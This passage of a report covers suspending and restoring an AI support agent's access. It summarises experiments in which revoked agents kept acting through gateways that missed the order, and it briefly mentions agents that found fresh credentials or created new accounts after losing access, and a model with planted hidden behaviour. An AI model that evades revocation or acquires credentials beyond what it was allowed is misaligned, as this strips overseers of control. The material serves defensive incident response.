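The API in the five steps above both receives and enforces the message. In larger systems, one component often receives the message and passes it to several gateways, and that handover can fail unnoticed. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested the effects of such failures. They studied revocation, but a suspension order is sent the same way.

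They divide the process into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0: issuer commit | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1: queued | The sender has put a signed order in its outgoing queue |
| C2: acknowledged | The receiver has confirmed that the order arrived |
| C3: stored | The receiver has verified the order and saved it |
| C4: enforced | Every gateway concerned has installed the refusal and sent a receipt |
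| C5: effect prevented | No forbidden change has taken effect through any of those gateways during a stated period |

When a console shows "revoked" after any of the first four stages, the suspension is still in progress, because only the last two stages concern what the agent can still do.

#### The 16-host experiment

The test ran on 16 cloud machines, eight of which were gateways. The others ran Keycloak (an open-source identity provider), its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that made the agent's calls, and a controller that introduced the fault. Receiver A passed orders to four gateways and receiver B to the other four.

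In each round the program sent 225 calls, 113 through receiver A's gateways and 112 through receiver B's. Every successful call created a file or a database row. The researchers counted the files and rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' responses, so a call that made a change was counted even if the gateway reported refusing it.

Each round had three phases:

1. **Normal delivery.** Keycloak ended the session and sent the order. Both receivers passed it on, and the gateways refused all 225 calls.
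2. **Fault.** A firewall rule blocked only the messages from receiver B to its gateways. Receiver B still acknowledged the order and stored it. Its gateways never got it, and all 112 of their calls took effect.
3. **Recovery.** The researchers removed the rule. Receiver B's gateways installed the refusal, and again no calls succeeded.

The results were identical in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines. In each set of 30 rounds, the faulty phase let through 3,360 of 6,750 calls, and each of those 3,360 changed a file or the database. On Keycloak's side, the order had fully succeeded every time.

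The share was 49.8% because the researchers had assigned almost half the calls to receiver B, so it does not measure how often such faults happen in real companies. The experiment does show that an acknowledgement and a stored copy can both be genuine while half the system still accepts the agent. Liu and colleagues got the same 112 changes when they replaced their own gateway code with a widely used policy engine and broke the update path to one of its two copies.

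Keycloak also lets receivers collect orders by polling, which worked in a separate test, but this doesn't automatically repair the fault. Once a receiver has acknowledged a pushed order, Keycloak no longer treats it as pending, so the receiver can't collect it by polling. The sender would have to keep the order open until the gateways had confirmed enforcement.

#### A live agent

The calls in that experiment were fixed in advance, but a real agent can react to a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore gave ten file and database tasks to an existing test agent running on the small model GPT-4.1 mini. They ran each task twice with normal delivery and twice with the fault. After the agent's first tool call, but before it saw the result, they revoked its access and waited until both receivers had verified the revocation order.

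| | Normal delivery | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes that took effect | 0 | 145 |

With normal delivery, the agent typically tried once or twice more before stopping, and none of the 31 calls got through. With the fault, it carried on working, and all 344 calls got through. The 145 changes came from 16 of the runs, and many of the other allowed calls changed nothing. The important difference is whether calls got through. The two totals aren't a fair measure of how much more an unrestrained agent attempts, because the refusals changed what the agent did next.

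#### Why the early stages can't settle the question

The paper's proof uses two imagined cases with identical evidence up to stage C3. In the first, every gateway then installs the refusal, while in the second, one gateway misses the order and a forbidden change goes through. A program that has evidence from only the first four stages must give the same answer in both cases, so it cannot confirm that the first suspension is complete without wrongly confirming the second. To tell the cases apart, it needs evidence from the gateways and from the systems the agent can change, or a guarantee that gateways fail closed when they lose contact.

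Liu and colleagues built a monitor that collects this evidence and returns one of four verdicts: complete, partly enforced, uncertain or violated. A late receipt cannot erase a violation, because enforcing the order at 09:00 does not undo a change made at 08:45. The researchers compared the monitor with simpler rules on eight prepared cases, only one of which was complete. A rule that treated storage as completion gave seven wrong answers, one that treated gateway receipts as completion gave five, and the monitor gave none. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, so the comparison tests the monitor's logic more than its practical value.

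They also simulated 1,000 gateways to compare ways of distributing orders. When the normal route to a fifth of the gateways failed, pushing orders with an independent repair route let through an average of 0.9 stale calls per gateway, while polling a log let through 50.5. The repairs used about 8 messages per gateway, compared with 6 for polling and 600 for checking every call. Checking every call and failing closed also blocked a fifth of legitimate access. When the normal route to half the gateways failed, the repair method needed 9.5 messages, which the researchers report as a failure because it exceeded the limit of 8.1 they had set beforehand.

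Liu and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The main experiment used one cloud region, one kind of fault, and an experimental Keycloak feature with connecting code they wrote themselves. The live test used one model on ten tasks. Of its 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation, only 4 completed the task correctly. Even a "complete" verdict covers only the listed gateways, the calls observed and the chosen period.

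Ferncliff can apply the same idea without building a monitor. It can try Harbor's credential at every gateway instead of just one, then search the booking database for changes made under Harbor's name since 08:25.

### What else has to be cut

Even if every gateway refuses Harbor's access token, work that Harbor started can continue under other credentials, most obviously its refresh token. If the team revokes only the access token, Harbor's program can use the refresh token to get a new access token. If the team revokes only the refresh token, the current access token works until it expires. Suspending the whole identity should stop both, as long as the provider checks the identity's status at every renewal.

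#### Sub-agents

Sub-agents are harder to deal with because the issuer may not know they exist. South explains that some tokens let the holder make a more restricted copy for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. If somebody then withdraws the parent's access, there is no clear way to pass the withdrawal down a chain of copies.

In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) stopped an agent in charge of five sub-agents and counted the tool calls the sub-agents kept making. With one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 calls in the 45 seconds he observed. Their tokens were valid for almost another hour, and at that rate they could have made about 14,000 calls before the tokens expired.

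His remedy is to make each sub-agent's credential depend on a regular signal from its parent. The parent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds. A sub-agent must attach a recent one whenever it proves its identity, and the receiving service checks the signature and age without contacting the issuer. When the heartbeats stop, the sub-agents' credentials soon stop working. The longest delay is

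W + h + ε

where W is the greatest age that services accept, h is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. With W at 30 seconds, h at 10 and ε at 1, the limit is 41 seconds. In the test with five sub-agents, which used shorter settings, they made 48 more calls in 12 seconds and then none. In another test with four levels of agents, stopping the top one cut off all 48 agents below it within 16 seconds.

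This method fails closed, so services treat a lost connection as a suspension. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts. Reducing W from 30 seconds to 10 raised that to 1.11%. The method also assumes that the company can stop the parent's heartbeats. A thief who copied the key that signs them could keep producing them elsewhere, and services would then need a separate order to reject that key.

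#### Accounts and queued work

An agent with enough access can create new accounts, as OpenAI's agents did in June 2026. Suspending the original identity leaves those accounts working. The team needs to list everything the identity created since the earliest suspicious date, and then everything those accounts created. According to Microsoft, deleting a blueprint in Entra automatically deletes the agent identities made from it and their user accounts, but disabling the blueprint leaves them all in place. Neither would remove an account the agent had opened with another company.

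Work can also continue without further use of a credential. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has queued a job and made a reservation with an outside provider. Its controller then cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the program has stopped. All three steps succeed, but the queue has already accepted the job, and another worker can still turn the reservation into a purchase.

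Their solution blocks the action at its destination, the system that would carry it out. That system refuses anything that depends on the withdrawn authority, including jobs it accepted earlier. In a small test without real outside services, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that withdrew the authority without blocking the action at its destination. The four runs with a block at the destination stopped it, even after a restart. If any evidence is missing, the method reports the result as uncertain, and it never treats a timeout as success.

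#### People and agents that share the access

Suspending a shared key or a borrowed account also cuts off everyone else who uses it. Giving each agent its own identity largely prevents this. In *Optional Traps* (2026), several AI agents, each with its own signed identity, attacked one gateway. The gateway cut off three of them as soon as they used a decoy credential and refused their next 58 requests, while the other agents kept their access.

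A shared sub-agent needs more careful treatment. Suppose Room-finder works for both Harbor and Concierge. Suspending it would interrupt service to Concierge's guests, but leaving it running would let it finish Harbor's tasks. Zhu and Wang propose recording which authority supports each piece of work. Room-finder could then continue a task if Concierge's authority alone were enough, and services would refuse any task that depended on Harbor's. This works only if somebody recorded that information before the incident. Otherwise, Ferncliff has to either interrupt Concierge's work or let Harbor's continue.

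The order of these steps matters, because an agent that can still obtain credentials may replace them as fast as the team removes them. For Harbor, a sensible order would be:

1. Stop the identity provider from issuing or renewing any credential for Harbor.
2. Block Harbor's identity and key at every gateway and service that accepts them.
3. Restrict the accounts and keys that Harbor created, including the second credential added under its name.
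4. Suspend sub-agents that work only for Harbor, and stop Harbor's tasks at the ones it shares.
5. Hold queued and scheduled jobs.
6. Test each gateway and check for new changes.

If Harbor is still altering bookings, somebody should block it at the booking API while a colleague does the first step.

### Promises made after the suspension

A company may also have to honour agreements an agent makes after its suspension. Under common law, an agent's actions can bind the principal (the person or company being represented) through apparent authority, which arises when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for it. That belief may persist after the principal withdraws the agent's actual authority if the outsider has had no notice of the change.

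The English case *Summers v Solomon* (1857) shows how this works between people. Solomon owned a jewellery shop that his nephew managed, and he regularly paid for stock the nephew ordered from Summers. The nephew left the job, ordered more jewellery in Solomon's name and disappeared with it. Solomon had to pay because nobody had told Summers that the nephew had left.

Harbor could put Ferncliff in a similar position. Suppose Harbor has been agreeing small fee waivers with hotels by email for eight months, and Ferncliff has honoured them all. The team suspends Harbor at 08:25, but the email service keeps accepting its token until 09:10. At 08:50 Harbor offers a hotel a waiver, and the hotel accepts. Ferncliff could prove from its records that Harbor had no authority by then, but the hotel had no way of knowing that.

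It is less certain how courts would apply the rule to software, which is not a legal person and so cannot be an agent in the traditional sense. A court might instead treat the email as Ferncliff's own statement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. That chatbot had not been suspended, so the case doesn't settle what happens after a suspension. Blycha and colleagues also argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not what legal authority it acted under or who is legally responsible.

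Until the law is clearer, the safest course is to give notice. When Ferncliff suspends Harbor, it can tell the hotels that deal with Harbor not to rely on its messages until further notice, without saying why. A public status list might help with hotels whose systems check it automatically, but a court might not count an entry as notice if the hotel never saw it. Ferncliff therefore needs an up-to-date list of the outsiders who deal with each agent, and a way to reach them other than the agent's email account.

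## The disruption a suspension causes and how access is restored

Suppose that by 08:40 every gateway is rejecting Harbor's key, tickets are piling up, and the head of support wants to know when Harbor will be back. In the cost rule, the single figure D covers all the harm of a mistaken suspension. That harm has several parts, some of which appear long after the suspension begins.

| Cost | Example at Ferncliff | When it appears |
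|---|---|---|
| Stopped work | Hotels wait for answers to their tickets | At once |
| Half-finished transactions | Ledger has paid a refund but not marked the booking as refunded | When somebody retries the refund |
| Failures in dependent systems | Concierge gives guests dates that Harbor would have corrected | When stored data goes out of date |
| Lost evidence | A restart clears Harbor's memory of the ticket it was working on | When investigators look for it |
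| Avoidance | An engineer runs the next agent under a personal account, so that security can't stop it | Months later |

Stopped work is the easiest effect to estimate, from the number of tickets and the time a person needs to handle each. Avoidance is the hardest to estimate and may do the most harm in the long run. After two or three needless suspensions, a department has good reason to ask for an exemption or to leave its next agent off the register. If that agent is later hijacked, the security team may be unable to suspend it.

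A justified suspension causes most of the same disruption as one triggered by a false alarm, so preparing for that disruption is useful in either case.

### Four interruptions

In each of the following four cases, software or people lost access they needed. One case involved an AI product and the other three are precedents from ordinary software, but none is the suspension of a single AI agent.

| Case | Kind of product | Trigger | What stopped | Duration |
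|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra, April 2025 | Ordinary software | False alerts about leaked credentials | Sign-in for users at many organisations | Until somebody cleared each account |
| Salesloft Drift, August–September 2025 | AI chat product | Theft of access tokens | Drift, and other Salesloft products' links to Salesforce | 11 days for Drift; 10 for the other links |
| Cloudflare, March 2025 | Ordinary software | Deletion of a credential still in use | All writes to a storage service and about 35% of reads | 1 hour 7 minutes |
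| Railway, May 2026 | Ordinary software | Mistaken suspension of a cloud account | Every customer's software, at the peak | About 8 hours |

#### Microsoft Entra: a precaution that looked like a leak

Microsoft discovered on 18 April 2025 that its internal logs contained some users' short-lived refresh tokens. It invalidated the tokens as a precaution, which accidentally generated alerts that those users' credentials might have leaked. This explanation comes from a statement by Microsoft's support staff, which Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reproduces second-hand. Microsoft had no sign that anyone had misused the tokens.

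The administrator who wrote the article lost access on the morning of Saturday 19 April, although the statement dates the alerts to the 20th. Microsoft's service health page showed no problem. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* adds that administrators at various organisations reported mass lockouts and that customers received different explanations.

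Withdrawing the tokens was sensible, and by itself would only have made people sign in again. The false reason given for the withdrawal caused the disruption, because Entra can block accounts it considers at risk. The administrator regained access by resetting the password. An agent usually can't do that for itself, so it would have stayed blocked until a person noticed, which could have taken longer because it was a holiday weekend. A company that withdraws credentials as a precaution should record that reason, so that other systems don't treat the withdrawal as proof of theft.

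#### Salesloft Drift: a suspension wider than the breach

Salesloft's Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales records. According to Google Cloud, all Drift tokens were revoked on 20 August. Customers then had to sign in again to reconnect Drift.

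On 28 August Salesforce disabled Drift's connection altogether, and later that day it disabled every other Salesloft app's connection "until further notice" (*Security Advisory*, 2025). Salesloft told customers that evening that there was no evidence anyone had compromised those other connections (*Salesforce Integrations*, 2025). Salesforce restored the other connections on 7 September, after the security firm Mandiant validated Salesloft's fixes. Drift itself was offline from 5 to 16 September.

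According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, customers could still send emails, make calls and import contacts from spreadsheet files while Salesforce was disconnected, but their activity no longer reached Salesforce. Salesloft's AI agents kept running, though one that summarises deals had to rely on data from before the disconnection. Both systems stayed in use, so their records diverged, and Salesloft's staff had to help customers reconcile them before turning synchronisation back on.

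Salesforce had reason to be cautious because Mandiant had not yet verified that Drift was separate from the rest of Salesloft's systems. If Salesloft could have proved this on 28 August, its other customers might have avoided much of the ten-day interruption. People kept working manually, but each day of this added records that somebody later had to reconcile.

#### Cloudflare: deleting a key still in use

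A mistake in credential rotation caused an outage at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Engineers were replacing the credentials that let one service reach its stored files. They accidentally installed the new credentials in a development copy of the service, then deleted the old ones, which the production service was still using (Jones, 2025, *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*).

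The deletion took time to spread, so failures began an hour later. The engineers first suspected the new credentials were slow to spread. They created another set and again installed it in the wrong copy. They found the real cause almost an hour after the failures began. Other products that relied on the storage failed too. Customers couldn't upload images or broadcast live video, and logs arrived up to 70 minutes late. Late logs are a particular problem during a security incident, because investigators may need them to decide what else to suspend. No data was lost, since every upload the service had confirmed was safe.

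Cloudflare now requires engineers to confirm from the logs that the new credential is in use before they delete the old one. If the engineers had disabled the old credential instead of deleting it, they could also have ended the outage by re-enabling it. The outage began an hour after the deletion, so a quiet first half hour doesn't show that a suspension is harmless.

#### Railway: nineteen minutes without access, eight hours without service

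Railway runs other companies' software, partly on Google Cloud. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes how an automated Google Cloud action wrongly suspended Railway's account, along with many others, on 19 May 2026. It gives the time of the suspension as 22:20 UTC, although Railway's monitoring had recorded failures from 22:10. Railway filed an urgent ticket at 22:22, and Google restored access to the account at 22:29.

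The outage lasted until about 06:14. Disks, machines and networking each needed separate recovery. Customers' software on Railway's own machines and on AWS was still running, but it became unreachable from 22:35 because Railway's network relied on a system on Google Cloud to locate it. The network had stored copies of those locations, but they had begun to expire. Once services returned, so many programs retried their requests that GitHub limited Railway's access, which blocked some users from signing in.

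In this case the outage lasted about 25 times as long as the loss of access, so a company that estimates D from the length of the suspension alone could set it far too low. The company may also lose customers. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Railway customer who made an emergency move to another provider, though that customer also blamed earlier problems. According to InfoQ, Google gave no public explanation.

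### Google Cloud's choice for exposed keys

Google Cloud lets customers decide in advance what happens when it finds one of their service-account keys in a public place. Google Cloud's *Restrict IAM service account usage* describes the two options:

- **DISABLE_KEY:** Google disables the key automatically.
- **WAIT_FOR_ABUSE:** Google leaves the key working, but may still disable it if somebody uses it in ways that harm the platform.

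In both cases, Google logs the exposure and notifies the project's owners and security contacts. Since 16 June 2024, Google has disabled leaked keys immediately by default (Liu and Martucci, 2024, *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys*).

The argument for disabling a leaked key at once is that attackers act quickly. Criminals search public code automatically for leaked keys, which they use to mine cryptocurrency or sell to other attackers. Hercz leaked a key, and an outsider tried it 80 seconds later. The waiting option also protects the customer less than its name suggests, because Google acts only on harm to its own platform. A thief who quietly copied Ferncliff's guest records might never cause such harm.

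A customer may want to wait before disabling a key because a production service may depend on it. Liu and Martucci accept that disabling the key could interrupt customers' work, so they let customers opt out. A customer who waits can avoid an outage by installing a new key before withdrawing the old one. But this only works if somebody responds quickly, so Google advises customers who opt out to subscribe to the relevant log events, keep their security contacts up to date and make sure those contacts respond.

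Under the cost rule, if there is a 90% chance that somebody will misuse the key, waiting is better only when disabling it needlessly would cause more than nine times the loss that disabling it would prevent. Some payment or medical services might meet that condition, but few support agents would.

Google's setting has no middle option like AWS's policy, which restricts an exposed key without disabling it, but a customer can choose a different setting for each project. Ferncliff could let Google disable exposed keys in every project except the one that handles refunds, and give each key in that project so few permissions that a thief could do little with it. The exception should last only until Ferncliff has a substitute for the refund agent.

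### Lowering the cost beforehand

#### Ranking agents by what depends on them

Planning begins with a list of what would stop if each agent stopped. Ferncliff's might look like this:

| Agent | What depends on it | Longest tolerable stop | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | All guest refunds | 1 hour | Finance staff pay urgent refunds by hand |
| Harbor | Replies to hotels and changes to holds | Half a day | Support staff answer, starting with today's arrivals |
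| Concierge | Answers to guests' questions | Several days | A web page with the front desk's number |

An agent's owner usually knows who uses it directly but may not know which other systems rely on its output. Railway's experience suggests asking what each system has stored and when that data will expire. If Concierge keeps a copy of Harbor's corrections for a day, guests will start getting wrong answers a day after the suspension, when nobody is looking for them.

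The ranking also helps in setting the threshold, since an agent's longest tolerable stop is a fair guide to how quickly D will grow. The agents at the top shouldn't be exempt from suspension, and they need a good fallback soonest.

#### A substitute or a manual fallback

A second copy of Harbor isn't much of a substitute. If it uses the same identity, the suspension stops it too. If it has its own identity but the same model and instructions, it may misread the same ticket. Similarly, Railway's system for directing network traffic could survive the loss of several machines, but all of them were on Google Cloud. A good substitute fails for different reasons from the agent it replaces. It could be a person, or a simple program that only extends holds for the hotel that sent the ticket.

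A manual fallback needs enough people. If Harbor handles 120 tickets a day and one person can handle 48, replacing it fully takes two and a half people. Ferncliff may not have them to spare, so it should decide beforehand which tickets can wait. Staff also need their own permissions in the booking system. If everyone is used to making changes through Harbor, the team may discover at 08:40 that only Harbor's key has permission to make them.

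AWS recommends building a circuit breaker into workflows that depend on an agent, so that they detect when the agent is unavailable and switch to a prepared fallback instead of failing with an error. At Ferncliff, a ticket that Harbor can't answer would go to a person's queue.

#### Safe stopping points

The damage from an interrupted transaction depends on where the interruption falls. Suppose Ledger handles a refund in four steps:

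| Last step completed | State after a suspension | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the request | No money has moved | The guest waits |
| 2. Send the payment | The booking still shows the refund as unpaid | Somebody pays it again |
| 3. Mark the booking as refunded | The records are right | The guest hasn't heard |
| 4. Email the guest | Finished | None |

The only dangerous gap is between the second and third steps. Letting Ledger finish any refund it has started would close that gap, but isn't safe if the team suspects hijacking. A better design makes the gap harmless by giving each request a unique number and having the payment service pay each numbered request only once. A person can then safely retry any refund whose state is unclear, using the same number.

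Some systems are never safe to stop completely. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a paper on AI that runs inside devices, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) warn that quarantining a healthy drone or interrupting a heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack. They recommend deciding beforehand what a device may keep doing while nobody can verify it. A drone might keep only the ability to land, and a heart monitor might go on measuring and sounding alarms but refuse new instructions.

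#### Rehearsal

The easiest way to rehearse a suspension is to talk it through. In the exercise that Synergetic Solutions wrote about Ferncliff, participants must answer based on the people, tools and plans they have today. This quickly shows whether anybody knows who is allowed to stop Harbor or where its key is.

A discussion is unlikely to uncover a dependency that none of the participants know about, so a company also needs to test by actually suspending agents. AWS recommends quarterly tests of isolation, circuit breakers and evidence capture. Ten minutes would be too short for a test suspension, because it would have missed both the hour's delay at Cloudflare and the expiry of Railway's stored directions. Ferncliff could suspend Harbor for half a day in a quiet week, with somebody ready to restore it, and then check whether everything that should have stopped did, and whether anything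 else stopped too.

### Restoring access

Research on attacks against AI agents has little to offer on recovery. A November 2026 review by Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, catalogued 452 safeguards from 98 sources and sorted them by purpose:

| Type of safeguard | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing attacks | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detecting them | 141 | 31.2% |
| Containing the damage | 48 | 10.6% |
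| Correcting what an attack changed | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recovering afterwards | 2 | 0.4% |

The last figure is imprecise. The two people who classified the safeguards initially agreed on the type in only 69% of the cases they both coded. Some measures could also fit more than one category, since the review counts revocation and logging as recovery but limited credentials as containment. Even if every corrective measure counted as recovery, though, the total would be 16 of 452, or 3.5%. The review covers published work up to July 2026, so it shows what researchers have written about, not what companies do. Much of the guidance on restoration therefore has to come from incidents like the four above.

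#### Preserve the evidence

A restart can erase an agent's memory, open sessions and pending work, which may show what the agent was trying to do. Restoration can also change records unintentionally. For example, Railway's recovery reset its customers' acceptance of its terms of service, so customers had to accept the terms again.

AWS advises saving the agent's state before cutting its access, which is the right order if saving takes seconds. If it took five minutes, Harbor would make about 14 more changes in the meantime, and a hijacker might use the time to erase traces. The team can act quickly and still keep the state by blocking Harbor's changes and exports at the gateway first, then saving its state, then stopping the program. It should also copy the booking API's log before the system deletes old entries.

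#### Establish the cause

The cause determines what has to change before the agent returns. If a ticket misled Harbor, the fix is to limit each ticket to the sender's own hotel. If the API returned other customers' records because a request lacked an identifier, the fix is to make the API refuse such requests. If somebody stole the key, Ferncliff needs a new key and has to find out how the old one leaked, because a new key kept in the same place may leak the same way.

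This step matters because agents that have lost their credentials may find others, as OpenAI learned after its evaluations resumed on 7 July. Pressure to resume work makes it tempting to skip the step.

#### Replace the credentials

In an ordinary rotation, the old and new credentials both work for a while, so nothing stops during the change. After a theft, the old one has to stay blocked. Ferncliff would issue a new key, install it in Harbor's production program, make one harmless call and check the API's log to confirm which key it used. Checking the log would have revealed Cloudflare's mistake before it caused an outage.

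Other people may have to revoke some of the credentials. Salesloft could invalidate the tokens it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves. If hotels have given Harbor keys to their own systems, Ferncliff needs to tell each hotel which key to replace and check that the hotel has replaced it.

#### Return access in stages

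Harbor doesn't have to get all its access back at once. Ferncliff might use four stages:

| Stage | What Harbor may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read tickets and draft replies for staff to send | One day with no attempt to reach another hotel's records |
| 2 | Change a booking after a person approves it | 50 changes in a row with no errors |
| 3 | Make up to ten changes an hour by itself, only for the hotel that sent the ticket | One week with no unexplained alarm |
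| 4 | Work normally, with the limit to one hotel kept permanently | – |

An agent that has made fifty correct changes could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%. The third stage therefore has an hourly limit, to keep any remaining errors few enough to correct by hand.

Salesloft also brought Drift back in stages, first chat and reporting, then connections to other companies' products. During testing, it warned customers to ignore any automatic messages from Drift. Ferncliff should likewise keep Harbor from emailing hotels until testing is finished.

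The backlog needs its own plan. If 300 tickets are waiting when Harbor returns, it may work through them so fast that the monitor suspends it again. Railway released its queued work gradually to avoid overwhelming its systems. Some tickets will also be out of date, such as a request to extend a hold that has since expired. Somebody has to remove those tickets or have Harbor recheck each request before acting on it. Somebody also has to compare the queue with the work staff did by hand.

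#### Name who approves

The people who approve restoring access should be named before the incident. At Ferncliff, the engineer who owns Harbor can confirm that it is doing the right work, and whoever led the investigation can confirm that the cause has been dealt with. Both should have to agree, because the engineer is under pressure to get support running again and the investigator will get the blame if the attack resumes. Each needs a deputy, because otherwise a harmless agent could stay suspended for days while one of them is on holiday.

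Sometimes another company decides when to restore access. Salesloft considered its own products safe, but Salesforce controlled the connection and relied on Mandiant's validation before restoring it. A company whose agents work in customers' systems would benefit from asking those customers in advance what evidence they would want before restoring access.

### When the cause stays unknown

If the booking API had kept its log for only a few hours, the record of the 01:10 export would be gone, and Ferncliff might never learn whether somebody tricked Harbor, Harbor malfunctioned, or an outsider had its key. Oesch and colleagues treat re-establishing trust after a compromise as an open research problem, so no standard procedure will settle the matter.

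A company can often protect itself against every plausible cause without knowing the real one. Ferncliff could replace the key, limit each ticket to its sender's hotel, make the API reject requests without a customer identifier, and go back to the previous version of the model if the provider still offers it. All of this might take a day or two. Harbor could then return at the first stage, with longer waits between stages than if the team had found the cause.

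This approach fails if one of the plausible causes has no affordable remedy. If the team suspects that somebody has planted hidden behaviour in the model, correct work under supervision is weak evidence that the agent is safe, because the trigger may not have appeared yet. The team can then rebuild the agent on another model or permanently restrict it to work that can do little harm. If neither is worth the money, the company should retire the agent and keep its record.

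The team should record that it never found the cause and list the explanations it couldn't rule out. If the same thing happens again, the earlier case will give the team less reason to believe that a harmless fault is responsible.

### Contesting a suspension

An owner who thinks a suspension is mistaken needs a quick way to contest it. The cases above varied widely. A user locked out of Entra could clear the alert with a password reset. Railway got its account back seven minutes after filing an urgent ticket, but it also had an account manager at Google to call, which a small customer may not have. Salesloft waited ten days for access to be restored to its other products.

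A fair procedure begins with a notice to the owner that gives:

- what the suspension covers, and what the agent can still do
- the evidence behind it, in enough detail to answer
- who can lift it, and how to reach that person at night
- when somebody will next review it

The notice must not go through the agent's own account, which may be blocked or controlled by an intruder. The team may also have to withhold some evidence if it suspects the owner, or if someone else could be reading the owner's email.

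The owner should answer with facts the team can check. A record showing that a hotel chain ordered 214 date changes yesterday could settle the matter in minutes, while "Harbor is working normally" doesn't help much. Someone other than the person who ordered the suspension should decide whether to restore access, because people find it hard to judge their own mistakes fairly when they are tired.

While the appeal is open, the disputed access should stay off, or an intruder could regain it by objecting. But the team can restore any access that is not in dispute. If the evidence concerns booking changes and nothing suggests that the key is stolen, Harbor can still draft replies. The company should also count successful appeals, since each is a confirmed false positive and helps correct the threshold. Owners who see the threshold corrected this way have less reason to hide their next agent.

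### Why a quarantine needs an end date

A quarantine is meant to be temporary, but without a deadline nobody has to decide whether to end it. The security team moves on to other alarms, the support staff get used to answering tickets by hand, and Harbor stays suspended for months. In practice, the company has then retired the agent without anyone judging whether it should. Meanwhile, the company keeps paying for the manual work, records diverge as Salesloft's and Salesforce's did, and the people who remember the incident forget the details or leave.

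Open-ended suspensions are common and understandable. Salesforce announced the Salesloft disconnection with no end date because it didn't know how long the investigation would take. It took the same kind of measure in June 2026, when it disabled the connection of another company's app, Klue Battlecards (Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026)). But a company can set a date for a decision without promising to restore access then. Even announcing "we will review this on Friday" would let customers decide whether to hire temporary staff or move to another product.

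If the date passes without a decision, what happens next should depend on how serious the quarantine is. A mild restriction after a weak alarm, such as blocking one of Harbor's tools for an hour, can lapse automatically. Most such alarms are false, and if staff had to lift every restriction by hand, harmless agents would slowly lose their access. Full suspension on strong evidence should not lapse, because an attacker could wait for it to end. It should stay in force while the case goes to a more senior manager who is responsible for both the lost work and the security risk.

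For Harbor, Ferncliff might set the first review for the end of the same day and a final decision for five business days later. At each review the approvers would restore some access, extend the suspension with a written reason and a new date, or retire the agent. Two extensions would be a sensible limit. If the company still can't say after three weeks what would make Harbor safe to restore, it should plan to work without the agent.
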